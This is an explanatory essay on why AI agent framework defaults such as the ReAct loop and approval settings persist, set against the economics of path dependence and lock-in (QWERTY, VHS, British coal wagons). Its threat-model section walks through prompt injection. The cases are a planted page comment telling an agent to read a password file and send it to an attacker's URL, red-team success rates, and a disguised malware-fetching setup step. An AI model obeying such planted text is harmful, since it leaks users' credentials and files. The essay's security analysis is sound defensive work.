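# How the default designs of AI agent frameworks were set, and why they are hard to change

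## Agent loops, defaults and threat models

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, to reach a goal. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, reads that text, carries out any action the model has chosen, and returns the result to the model as more text. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way, and so do agents that browse the web or sort email. Many developers start from a framework, a reusable code library such as LangChain that supplies this loop ready-made.

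The word "agent" had no agreed meaning for a long time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", after gathering 211 different definitions on Twitter. This cycle is the agent loop, and its usual form is called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call ReAct the default architecture for agents built on language models. A default is what a system does unless someone chooses otherwise.

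### One task through the loop

Without error handling, the loop fits in six lines:

```
context = instructions + tool list + user's request
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    if reply has no tool call: return reply
    result = harness.run(reply.tool_call)
    context = context + reply + result
```

*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) defines the context as the complete input to a single model call. A tool call is a structured request for the harness to run a named function with given arguments.

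Suppose a user asks a coding agent to summarise a web page. The table lists what enters the context. The order roughly follows *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's agent, but here the agent fetches a page where Bolin's example reads a file.

| Stage | What enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | General instructions and the list of tools | The vendor, plus the makers of any tools the user has added |
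| Start | A note on what the agent may touch and when it must ask | The vendor's template, filled in from the settings |
| Start | Project instructions and the current folder | The user, colleagues, the harness |
| Request | The request for a summary, with the page's address | The user |
| First model call | A tool call to fetch that address | The model |
| Harness runs the tool | The text of the page | Anyone able to put text on the page |
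| Second model call | The summary, which ends the loop | The model |

The harness resends the whole context with every call. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one, which lets OpenAI reuse earlier computation. The page's text therefore stays in the context for the rest of the conversation unless the harness compresses it to save space. The items are labeled by role, and Bolin describes four roles in decreasing order of weight (system, developer, user and assistant). But the labels work only as well as the model has learned to follow them. In the system model of *Silent Egress* (2026), the component that assembles the context is the trust boundary, and it merges the user's instructions and outside web content into one flat sequence.

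At the second model call, the model could have output another action, such as opening a linked page with the rest of the article. Nobody has to foresee that need or write code for it. Much of the loop's appeal is that it works on websites whose owners never prepared for agents.

### Architectural and configuration defaults

Some defaults are built into the structure of the program. One is that the model chooses each action after reading outside text. Piet and colleagues propose instead that a model write a complete program for the task before it sees any page, so that page text can fill in values or determine which branch runs but cannot add new actions. Another default is the single shared context. A harness could instead pass the page to a separate model that has no tools and can only return a summary, which would be enough for this task. A developer has to rebuild part of the harness to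 change either default.

Configuration defaults are settings that a user can change, such as whether commands need approval. Claude Code long asked by default before running commands or modifying files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, and users could turn this off with a flag whose name includes the word "dangerously". A less visible default affects add-on tools, which many agents connect to through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for linking agents to tools and data. If the line that loads an MCP tool names a software package but no version, the installer picks the version, and it may pick different code next month. A user can fix this by adding a version number to the line. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,171 public code repositories and found lines with no version in 260 of the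 1,063 assembled agent setups that configured MCP.

Settings can limit the effects of an architectural default without removing it. For example, with approval switched on, a hostile page can still influence what the model proposes to do, but the user can refuse.

### Why a default binds

Few people change default settings, even when they can. Spool (2011), in *Do users change their settings?*, recalls asking people in the early days of the PC to send in the file where Microsoft Word kept its 150-odd settings. Several hundred did, and fewer than 5% of them had changed anything. Word shipped with automatic saving switched off, so nearly all of them worked without it, and the users Spool's team interviewed assumed that Microsoft had its reasons. In fact, a programmer had filled the file with zeros as a stopgap, zero meant "off", and nobody ever told him what the real defaults should be.

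Spool's sample was self-selected, and the programmers and designers in it had often changed more than 40% of the settings. Programmers are also the main users of coding agents. But technical users don't always change many settings. In 2015 Xu, Jin and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, studied software that system administrators run, including the settings of many thousands of customers of one commercial storage product. Across the systems they examined, a majority of users had set only 6.1% to 16.7% of the available parameters. Of the 620 user-reported configuration problems they reviewed, between 17.5% and 53.3% arose because someone had kept a default that didn't suit local conditions.

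The evidence on whether people change the defaults of AI agents is mixed. Galster and colleagues looked at 2,853 repositories that use AI coding tools and found that most add a file of written instructions and little else. Only Cursor's rules files and the settings files of Google's Gemini tool also passed 20% adoption, leaving aside Codex, for which they had only four repositories. But they could examine only files committed to a shared repository, and people often keep permission settings on their own machines. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 49.5% of active command-line users had by June 2026 written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

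People do revisit defaults that interrupt them, and they change them in the direction of fewer interruptions. Claude Code's prompts got in the way dozens or hundreds of times a day, while Word's missing autosave caused no trouble until the computer crashed. Unpinned package versions don't interrupt anyone, and neither does the agent loop, since users never see a dialogue box about whether the model should read a stranger's web page before it picks the next command.

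Unlike a user, a company that controls a configuration default can quickly reverse it for everyone who has not chosen a setting. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic started new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in "auto mode", where an automated classifier reviews each action in place of the user. This single release automatically moved over anyone who had never picked a mode. People who had picked one kept it, though some got a one-time question about switching.

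### A threat model for the example agent

Whether a default is safe depends on who might abuse it. A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they can reach, and what needs protection. The one for the page-summarising agent can be short. In this example, the agent runs on the user's laptop without a sandbox (an enforced limit on the files, network and programs it can access) and has three tools, which fetch pages, read files and run shell commands.

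A web agent reads text from the user and from everyone who can place words on the page, including its author, commenters, advertisers, and anyone able to insert elements that human visitors never see. In their threat model for web agents, Piet and colleagues treat website owners as trustworthy, reasoning that an attack on visitors would ruin the owner's reputation. That assumption is reasonable for a large shop but too generous for an agent that will open any address, because an attacker can own the page.

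The agent acts with the user's authority, so a command that the harness runs under the user's account can open whatever the user can open, including saved passwords and logged-in services. Writing a summary requires none of this access, but the agent has a shell because the product ships with one.

The agent could send out the user's private files and credentials, or delete or alter the user's work. The summary could also be wrong in a way that suits someone else.

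The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, repeats a practitioners' rule of thumb that an agent is at high risk of leaking data if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". The example agent has all three, and would still have them without the shell, because it can send data out by fetching a page. An attacker can have the agent request a URL on the attacker's server with the stolen data added to the end of the URL.

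### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

This threat model highlights prompt injection, in which an agent reads text as data but follows it as an instruction. For example, a comment below the article might state that any assistant summarising the page must first read the user's password file and then open a certain address with the contents attached. At the second model call, the context contains both that comment and the user's request. If the model acts on the comment, it produces an ordinary tool call, which the harness runs like any other, so nothing has malfunctioned in the usual sense. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) traces the weakness to the way a harness feeds a model: a template flattens the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, and the model processes a command hidden in an email through the same mechanism as a command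 from its user. SQL injection involves a similar confusion of data and command, where text typed into a web form becomes part of a database query.

Piet and colleagues distinguish two goals an attacker might have. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker adds actions that the task never contained, as with the password file. In outcome manipulation, the agent still does its task, but the result favours the attacker, as when the summary of a product page leaves out the safety recall. Fixing the program in advance blocks hijacking but leaves some room for manipulation. Their definition excludes a page that is merely false, because such a page would mislead a human reader too.

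How often injection succeeds depends heavily on the model and the harness. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against the versions of Claude Code and Codex current in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Anthropic models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic review on and 19.03% with full access. These are strong results for auto mode, but Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who can practice on the actual target is more likely to succeed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wanted more independent confirmation. He described an attack that he doubted any reviewer could catch, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests.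 This looks like routine setup, but the helper program that fetches the files is itself the malware.

Long before language models, security engineers called the underlying problem the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program with authority that someone tricks into using it on their behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a lightly altered story from the timesharing company Tymshare. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to overwrite that file, but the compiler was, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

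Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and its user, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. He proposed giving a program the permission and the file together, as one object called a capability, so that a file name alone would not be enough to open a file. The summarising agent is in a worse position than the compiler, because the compiler received the user's file name in a known place, while an agent receives its instructions and the text it reads in a single stream. Hardy also observed that the code for debugging output was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler more authority.

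### Fail-safe defaults

All of these choices can be judged by the principle of fail-safe defaults, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a system denies access unless someone has granted it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to detect. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user is refused access and complains, and somebody fixes it. If a designer instead lists what to forbid and forgets an item, the system allows the access, and in normal use nobody notices.

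The example agent fails this test because it has shell access that nobody granted it for summarising a page. A sandbox that blocks the network until the user names the permitted sites would pass. Approval prompts pass in principle, because each action waits for a person to allow it. But when Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one plainly dangerous command each among their prompts, only 13.6% refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, even though it works by identifying what to forbid, the approach Saltzer and Schroeder warned against, and anything it misses runs without warning. Another of their principles helps explain the result: protection must be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine, and constant prompts are not. A default therefore has to be judged both by the access it initially grants and by how people behave once they use it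 regularly.

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about programs' access to stored information. If we extend their principle from access to influence, every product that uses the standard loop falls short of it, because text from a stranger's page can influence the next action without anyone having given it permission. The loop can still be a reasonable choice because it is simple and flexible, and Piet and colleagues themselves accept that some open-ended tasks need a model that reacts to what it finds.

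## How an early choice becomes hard to reverse

A design can stay in use because nothing better is available, or because switching has come to require too much money or work. The two cases are hard to tell apart because people keep using the design in both. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how to distinguish them, with much of the debate focused on the typewriter keyboard.

The central idea is path dependence, which means an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present costs and merits. The economist Douglas Puffert gives railway track as an example. On more than half of the world's railway routes, the rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart. George Stephenson had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for many others. Engineers have usually preferred a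 wider track, but trains built for one width can't run on another, so new railways nearly always copied the lines they connected to.

### The typewriter and David's three conditions

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) asked why computers still have a keyboard layout from the 1870s. Christopher Sholes had spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard so that his typewriter's typebars would clash less often. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers soon sold typewriters without typebars, which didn't need Sholes's arrangement. One competing layout, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY.

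David's explanation starts in the late 1880s with the arrival of touch typing, which teachers adapted to QWERTY from the outset. He identified three conditions that then kept the layout in place. The first, technical interrelatedness, means that the parts of a system have to match: a typewriter and a typist's skill are worth little to an office unless both use the same layout. The second is economies of scale. Every office that bought a QWERTY machine gave students more reason to learn QWERTY, and every trained student gave offices more reason to buy one, so the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread. David called the third quasi-irreversibility of investment. A typist trained on one layout couldn't transfer that training to another, and employers had little reason to pay for retraining that she could take to her next job.

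Manufacturers could fit a different keyboard quite cheaply, but typists could not easily learn one, so the manufacturers adapted. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option. A design's installed base is the users, skills and equipment that depend on it, and in this case the typists' skills were the hardest part to change.

David called the result lock-in. In a locked-in market, each adopter keeps the design because they would lose more than they gained by switching alone. A typist who learned a better layout by herself would have found few offices with machines that used it.

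### Arthur's model in numbers

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) built a simple model of how early chance can decide such a contest. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half lean towards A and half towards B. Arthur used symbols, but numbers make the model easier to follow. Suppose that, before anyone has used either technology, an A-leaning adopter values A at 10 and B at 8, while a B-leaning adopter values A at 8 and B at 10. Each adoption of a technology then adds 0.5 to its value for later adopters, perhaps because experience has made it more reliable.

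At first, everyone follows their own taste. But a B-leaning newcomer is comparing two sums:

```
value of A = 8  + 0.5 × (earlier adopters of A)
value of B = 10 + 0.5 × (earlier adopters of B)
```

A newcomer who prefers B will still choose A once A leads by more than four adopters, which is the difference in taste (2) divided by the gain per adopter (0.5). With nine earlier adopters of A and four of B, for example, the newcomer gets 12.5 from A and 12 from B. Newcomers who prefer A choose it anyway, so from then on every newcomer chooses A and its lead keeps growing. The same would have happened in B's favour if B had moved more than four ahead.

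Until one side gets that far ahead, the lead moves up and down like the running difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. On average it takes 25 arrivals for one technology to get five ahead. The market stays open much longer if each adopter adds less. In Puffert's version of the model, adapted from Arthur's 1989 article, each adopter adds only 0.1, so the lead has to exceed 20, and the average wait is 441 arrivals. In both versions A and B have equal chances at the start, and even someone who knew every preference and payoff couldn't predict the winner.

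This instability comes from increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns because the good dam sites run out. When returns diminish, the technology that has fallen behind becomes the better choice, so market shares stabilize regardless of the order in which adopters arrive. Arthur also noted that increasing returns may not last. If a technology stops improving with use after a while, both rivals can survive.

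In the model, reversing the outcome also takes a larger subsidy the longer one waits. When A leads by nine adopters to four, a subsidy of 1 for choosing B wins back the B-leaning newcomers. At 30 to 10, those newcomers get 23 from A and 15 from B, so the subsidy would have to exceed 8, and the gap grows by 0.5 with each arrival. Arthur concluded that once the market has excluded a technology, small subsidies do nothing for it, but a large enough one can shift the whole market to it.

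So far neither technology is better for everybody. Arthur's second case, with identical adopters, can produce a result that they would regret. Puffert reprints the payoffs:

| Earlier adopters of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

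The first adopter can get a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. The second faces the same choice, with A at least as attractive as before and B still at 4. Everyone after that also chooses A, so nobody tries B, although its payoff would have matched A's after 30 adopters and risen well above it after that. If 100 people adopt, and each group of ten receives the payoff at the head of its column, A yields 1,450 in total and B would have yielded 1,750. Chance plays no role in this case, because A wins in any order of arrival. Nobody starts using B because its first users would have to accept a lower payoff for the benefit of later ones.

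Arthur kept the model simple with some strong assumptions. Adopters have to replace a worn-out machine and so can't wait, they gain nothing from people who adopt after them, and nobody owns or promotes either technology.

### Three degrees of path dependence

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged those assumptions in their 1995 article *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They agreed that the past shapes the present, but thought that this alone was no reason to call an outcome a mistake. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence and illustrated them with the contest between the VHS and Betamax video cassette formats.

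If the two formats were equally good and VHS won by luck, the early choice had lasting effects but nobody lost by it. This is first-degree path dependence. If Betamax was going to turn out better but nobody could have known it when VHS took over, the path dependence is second-degree. People may regret the choice, but it was sensible given what they knew. Third-degree path dependence requires that somebody knew, or could have found out, that Betamax was better, that there was a feasible way to get it adopted, and that the gain would have exceeded the full cost. Only the third degree counts as a failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that anyone had documented a real case.

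They argued that such failures should be rare because someone can usually make money by preventing them. In Arthur's table, a person who knows the whole B row could buy the rights to B, pay the early adopters to choose it, and recover the money from later ones. The owner of B can afford to outbid the owner of A because B eventually creates more value. Liebowitz and Margolis put B's total at 2,090, but the payoffs in Puffert's copy of the table add up to 1,750. The argument works with either figure. If nobody knows the B row, choosing A is at most a second-degree mistake.

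This argument is good for technologies that somebody owns. It is weaker for a programming habit or an open standard, because someone who pays early adopters to use it has no obvious way to charge later ones. Arthur's model covers only technologies that are open to everyone and that nobody can price.

The real history of video recorders fits the objection. Betamax went on sale in April 1975, and VHS reached American shops in the summer of 1977. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax there, mainly because its larger cassette could record for longer, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Betamax's two-year head start was not enough to lock the market in. Increasing returns still had an effect, but they favored the later entrant. Puffert cites research by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others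 doing so.

### The dispute over the Dvorak keyboard

David's argument that QWERTY was a costly mistake depends on there being a better keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the evidence and found almost nothing to show that QWERTY was worse than David's alternative, the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. David had repeated a claim from wartime US Navy experiments that retraining typists on that layout would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

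Liebowitz and Margolis gave the details in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in the magazine Reason. Several major libraries could not supply the Navy report, and the two eventually found a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which shrinks the measured improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's gain by almost half. They also cited a report that Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, had run the experiment himself.

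They put more trust in a mid-1950s test by Earle Strong for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government. Ten government typists who switched to the Dvorak layout needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. Strong advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY training.

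Liebowitz and Margolis wrote as defenders of free markets, and the magazine article is openly polemical, but their criticism of the Navy study is convincing because it relies on numbers in the study's own footnotes. Strong's test is weaker evidence about which keyboard is better. He retrained people who already typed on QWERTY, so he mainly measured the effort of switching, which doesn't matter to a beginner choosing a layout. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% ahead, and Puffert reports an estimate of about 10% from the design researcher Donald Norman. Dvorak is probably somewhat better, but not by enough to make switching worthwhile for a trained typist.

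How QWERTY won in the first place is less clear. Liebowitz and Margolis challenged the many popular accounts in which a touch typist's victory on a Remington at an 1888 contest in Cincinnati settled the matter. They showed that such contests were common and that typists on other machines did well in them, including a man who reached 179 words in a minute on a rival Caligraph in 1889. But David's explanation depended much more on typing schools than on one contest. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis suggested rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but didn't show that the manufacturers had done so.

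### David's reply

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that his critics had attacked a claim he wasn't making. He defined a path-dependent process as one that can't escape the effects of its own history. Such a process can have a good or bad result. He used "lock-in" for a stable state that a system leaves only when disturbed from outside. His example was the American telephone industry, where microwave transmission undermined a long-standing system of regulation from the 1950s onwards and eventually helped break up AT&T.

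He also thought that the third degree was close to a contradiction. If everybody would be better off after paying every cost of the move, including the cost of getting everyone to agree, it is hard to see why they wouldn't move. Liebowitz and Margolis had found no examples, but very few cases could have met their definition. The definition also left out the possibility that an earlier choice could have avoided the cost of moving altogether. He argued that people spend a lot on patches for old decisions and call it progress. His example was the year 2000 bug, a flaw in the way older software stored dates, which he had estimated in an earlier paper would probably cost $300 billion to fix.

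*At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) also responds to a common argument for QWERTY. Sceptics had asked why a company with 3,000 typists had not already changed keyboards if another layout was better. David considered this circular, because if the failure to switch proves that switching isn't worthwhile, no evidence could ever reveal a bad standard. He proposed that a historian should instead show that several stable paths were open at some point, and that whatever selected one of them had little to do with the consequences we now care about.

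David was right to separate path dependence from inefficiency. But in 1985 he had written that competition drove the industry into "standardization on the wrong system", and had supported this with the Navy's figures. Readers had good reason to think he was claiming a costly error, and his critics had better evidence about the size of that error.

### Kay's typebar experiments

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, later examined whether QWERTY had been a sensible design to begin with. In early Remington typewriters the typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam if a typist struck them in quick succession. A good layout therefore had to keep letters that often follow each other in English from being neighbours in the circle, but it didn't matter whether they were neighbours on the keyboard.

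Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, searched the text of *A Tale of Two Cities* for pairs of letters that would have been risky neighbours on the Remington No. 7 of 1896. A typist copying the novel would have met such a pair about once every 860 words with QWERTY, every 14 words with an alphabetical keyboard, and every 27 with Dvorak's layout. The alphabetical keyboard is the fairer comparison because Sholes had started with it, while Dvorak designed his layout decades later for typists' hands and not for this mechanism. Kay concluded that QWERTY owed its success to technical merit and not to historical accident.

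Two years earlier, Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, had taken similar results as strong support for David and Arthur, even though they seem to count against David. His reason was that the problem QWERTY solved so well was temporary. Later machines had no circle of typebars, but the layout stayed. He added that in a market without barriers, even a 2% to 6% advantage should normally be enough for a rival to win. The two readings are compatible. Sholes had a good reason for his layout, but by the time that reason no longer applied, typists had already learned the layout.

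### When nobody makes a choice

An early decision can also last because people don't compare it with the alternative. In Arthur's model, everyone compares A with B before choosing, but most of the Word users who left automatic saving switched off had made no comparison.

The best-known evidence comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that changed its retirement savings plan in April 1998. Employees previously had to sign up. Under the new rule, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund, though they could leave the plan, save more or pick another fund. Participation was 86% among people hired under the new rule and 49% among those hired in the year before it, even though the earlier group had worked there longer.

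The new default also affected how people saved. More than half of the participants hired under automatic enrolment kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that very few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as advice, much as Word's users assumed that Microsoft had reasons for its defaults. They compared people hired at different times in a single company rather than running a randomised experiment, but it is hard to think of another reason why so many new employees would have ended up with that combination.

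Switching costs of the kind David described can't explain this, because changing a contribution rate takes a form and a few minutes and doesn't depend on what colleagues do. This is also much easier to fix than the keyboard layout, since the company only had to change its own rule. The Apple IIc computer of the 1980s had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, which removed the hardware cost, but a QWERTY typist who pressed it still had to learn to type again.

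### A test for lock-in

A design's survival is therefore weak evidence of lock-in. For keyboards and agent loops alike, four questions help separate the possible explanations: was there an alternative, did people know about it, how much money or effort would switching take, and who would have to provide it?

Britain's coal wagons show why the last question matters. British railways carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. People knew that railways elsewhere used larger ones, and the economist Thorstein Veblen was making fun of the British wagons as early as 1915. Switching would have meant replacing the wagons and much of the equipment around them, but according to research by Scott that Puffert summarises, it would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% on the investment. Scott also found that few coal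 users benefited from the small wagons, which another historian, Van Vleck, had defended as a convenient way to make small deliveries.

Collieries and other private owners would have had to pay to replace many of the wagons, while the savings would have gone largely to the railways, and only after most of the old wagons had disappeared. Regulation also required the railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate their owners, so no railway could make the change profitable by itself. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries. Puffert considers this a strong example of an inefficient outcome, but he leaves open whether it reaches the third degree, because Scott didn't estimate what it would have cost to change the rules and the ownership earlier.

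The answers to the first two questions depend on the date. QWERTY was a good choice for Sholes in 1873, when the obvious alternative was an alphabetical keyboard that jammed, whatever one thinks of Dvorak's layout today. The third question has two answers, one for a person who switches alone and one for everybody switching together. If switching is expensive only for someone who does it alone, coordination may be enough. North American railways had six widely used track widths by the 1870s, but they moved to a common standard fairly quickly once long-distance traffic made it worthwhile, helped by companies that ran lines in several regions and by cooperation between independent ones. Spain still has its own track width, and converting it would cost an estimated $5 billion, so even a coordinated switch would be expensive.

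## From the ReAct paper to the standard framework loop

The standard agent loop has a much shorter history than the typewriter keyboard. It went from a research paper in October 2022 to the core of a widely used framework in October 2025, and papers, release notes and interviews give dates for most of the steps. Meanwhile, other people published attacks on the loop and designs that might have replaced it.

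### What ReAct added

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) credits Inner Monologue, a robotics project from earlier that year, with the first loop that fed the results of actions back to a language model. Its own contribution was to let the model write notes to itself between actions.

In their notation, an agent picks its next action from a set A, such as searching for a page or clicking a button. ReAct adds a second set, L, which contains any text the model could write:

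```
available actions = A ∪ L
```

An action from L is a "thought". It doesn't affect the environment, so the environment returns nothing, but it stays in the agent's context and can guide later steps. The model might use a thought to split a question into parts, pick a date out of a page, or note that a search failed and suggest another.

For the main experiments, Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM-540B model without training it further. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, each a person's record of thoughts, actions and results on one task. They wrote six for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and three for Fever, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The people writing the examples typed what they were thinking above each action, so anyone with access to a capable model could copy the method in an afternoon.

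For these two tasks the agent had three commands. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page didn't exist. `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence containing that string, like the find function in a browser. `finish[answer]` ended the task. Better retrieval tools existed, but the researchers wanted the model to find information by reasoning.

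### Mixed results

The scores for PaLM-540B, in per cent, were not an obvious triumph:

| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought (reasoning without actions) | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Majority answer from 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct and the majority method | 35.1 | 64.6 |
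| Best systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

ReAct beat chain-of-thought on Fever but lost to it on HotpotQA, where it also did slightly worse than a model answering directly without tools. The researchers read 200 of the HotpotQA answers to find out why. Invented facts caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures they examined and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same step. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

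The case for ReAct is stronger on tasks that require many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, ReAct completed 71% of the games, against 45% for an agent that acted without thoughts. Both figures are for the best of six prompts. ReAct averaged 57% across its six prompts, and its worst, at 48%, still beat the best prompt without thoughts. On WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, ReAct bought a suitable item 40% of the time, compared with 30.1% for the version without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

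These results are relevant to modern agents, whose work is more like ALFWorld than a quiz. The results don't show that the loop was better than every other way of using tools, because Yao and colleagues did not test an agent that plans all its steps before acting. They also found that the method depended on a strong model. When they prompted two smaller versions of PaLM on HotpotQA, ReAct did worst of the four methods, and it did best only after they trained the models on 3,000 successful examples.

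### The limits that stayed in the laboratory

In their ethics statement, Yao and colleagues warned that a model connected to the web or the physical world could look up private information or take harmful actions. They reduced this risk by limiting their agents to Wikipedia and WebShop, which held no private information, and to actions that were not dangerous. The agents could not edit Wikipedia, and their purchases on WebShop cost nobody any money. The researchers asked others to be aware of the risks before designing larger experiments.

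This precaution was sensible and, in effect, strict. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could have planted an instruction on a page, but the worst it could have done was spoil an answer or waste a few searches. The paper's statement is about harm a model does by itself and doesn't discuss planted instructions.

The limits came from the three commands and the simulated shop, not from ReAct as a method. A developer who copied the prompt format and the loop would supply different tools.

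By 2023, developers were giving agents tools that could do much more than those in the ReAct experiments. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that could search, read the page the user had open, fetch any URL, read and send email, look through an address book, and store notes for later. The researchers fed it prepared content, so no real email went out. But *Prompt injection* (Willison, April 2023) described a working prototype by Justin Alvey that took spoken instructions, searched his email and sent replies. Such an assistant has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta", while the ReAct experiments had at most one.

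### LangChain and ease of use

Harrison Chase released the first version of LangChain on 24 October 2022, the same month the ReAct paper appeared. *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (Chase, 2025) describes it as a side project of perhaps 800 lines. Chase had met people at meetups who were experimenting with language models, noticed that they kept building the same few things, and put those patterns into a Python package.

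LangChain added the agent loop after its first release. According to its own timeline, that release had a common interface to different models and a set of "chains", in which the developer fixes the steps in advance. For example, a chain might always retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. LangChain added its first general-purpose agents in December 2022 and took their design from the ReAct paper. The model wrote a tool call as structured text, and the library parsed the text to determine which tool to run.

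ChatGPT came out a month after LangChain's first release, and many developers suddenly wanted to build something with a language model. *LangChain's Second Birthday* (Chase, 2024) attributes the package's success to how easy it was to start using, since it supported the three most popular model providers and its ready-made chains let people begin with five lines of code. By October 2024, developers had downloaded it more than 130 million times.

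Developers could have written the loop without LangChain. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, says his own version took a few dozen lines of Python and that he was excited by how simple it was. LangChain saved developers more work by providing connections to models, databases and other services than by providing the loop, and it had over 700 of these connections by 2024. The loop spread partly because it was trivial to write, and a developer who abandoned it at this stage would have thrown away very little code.

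### AutoGPT and function calling

AutoGPT, an open-source program that became famous in the spring of 2023, took the idea to its limit by letting the model decide everything except the user's goal. It became one of the most popular projects ever on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, but the excitement was over by late summer. It was also expensive. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) noted in *ReWOO* that a single request with several steps could easily cost more than a dollar.

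In Sequoia Capital's 2024 interview *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, Chase said that AutoGPT had been too general and unconstrained. He said that businesses usually had a specific task in mind and rules about how to do it, and that models struggled to make a long plan, follow it, and detect when they had finished.

AutoGPT faded, but on 13 June 2023 OpenAI gave official support to the pattern behind it by introducing function calling. (LangChain's timeline mistakenly dates this to March.) A developer sends the model a list of functions and descriptions of their arguments, and the model can reply with a tool call in a fixed format. In a note that day titled *OpenAI*, Willison called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern", with models that OpenAI had trained to carry it out.

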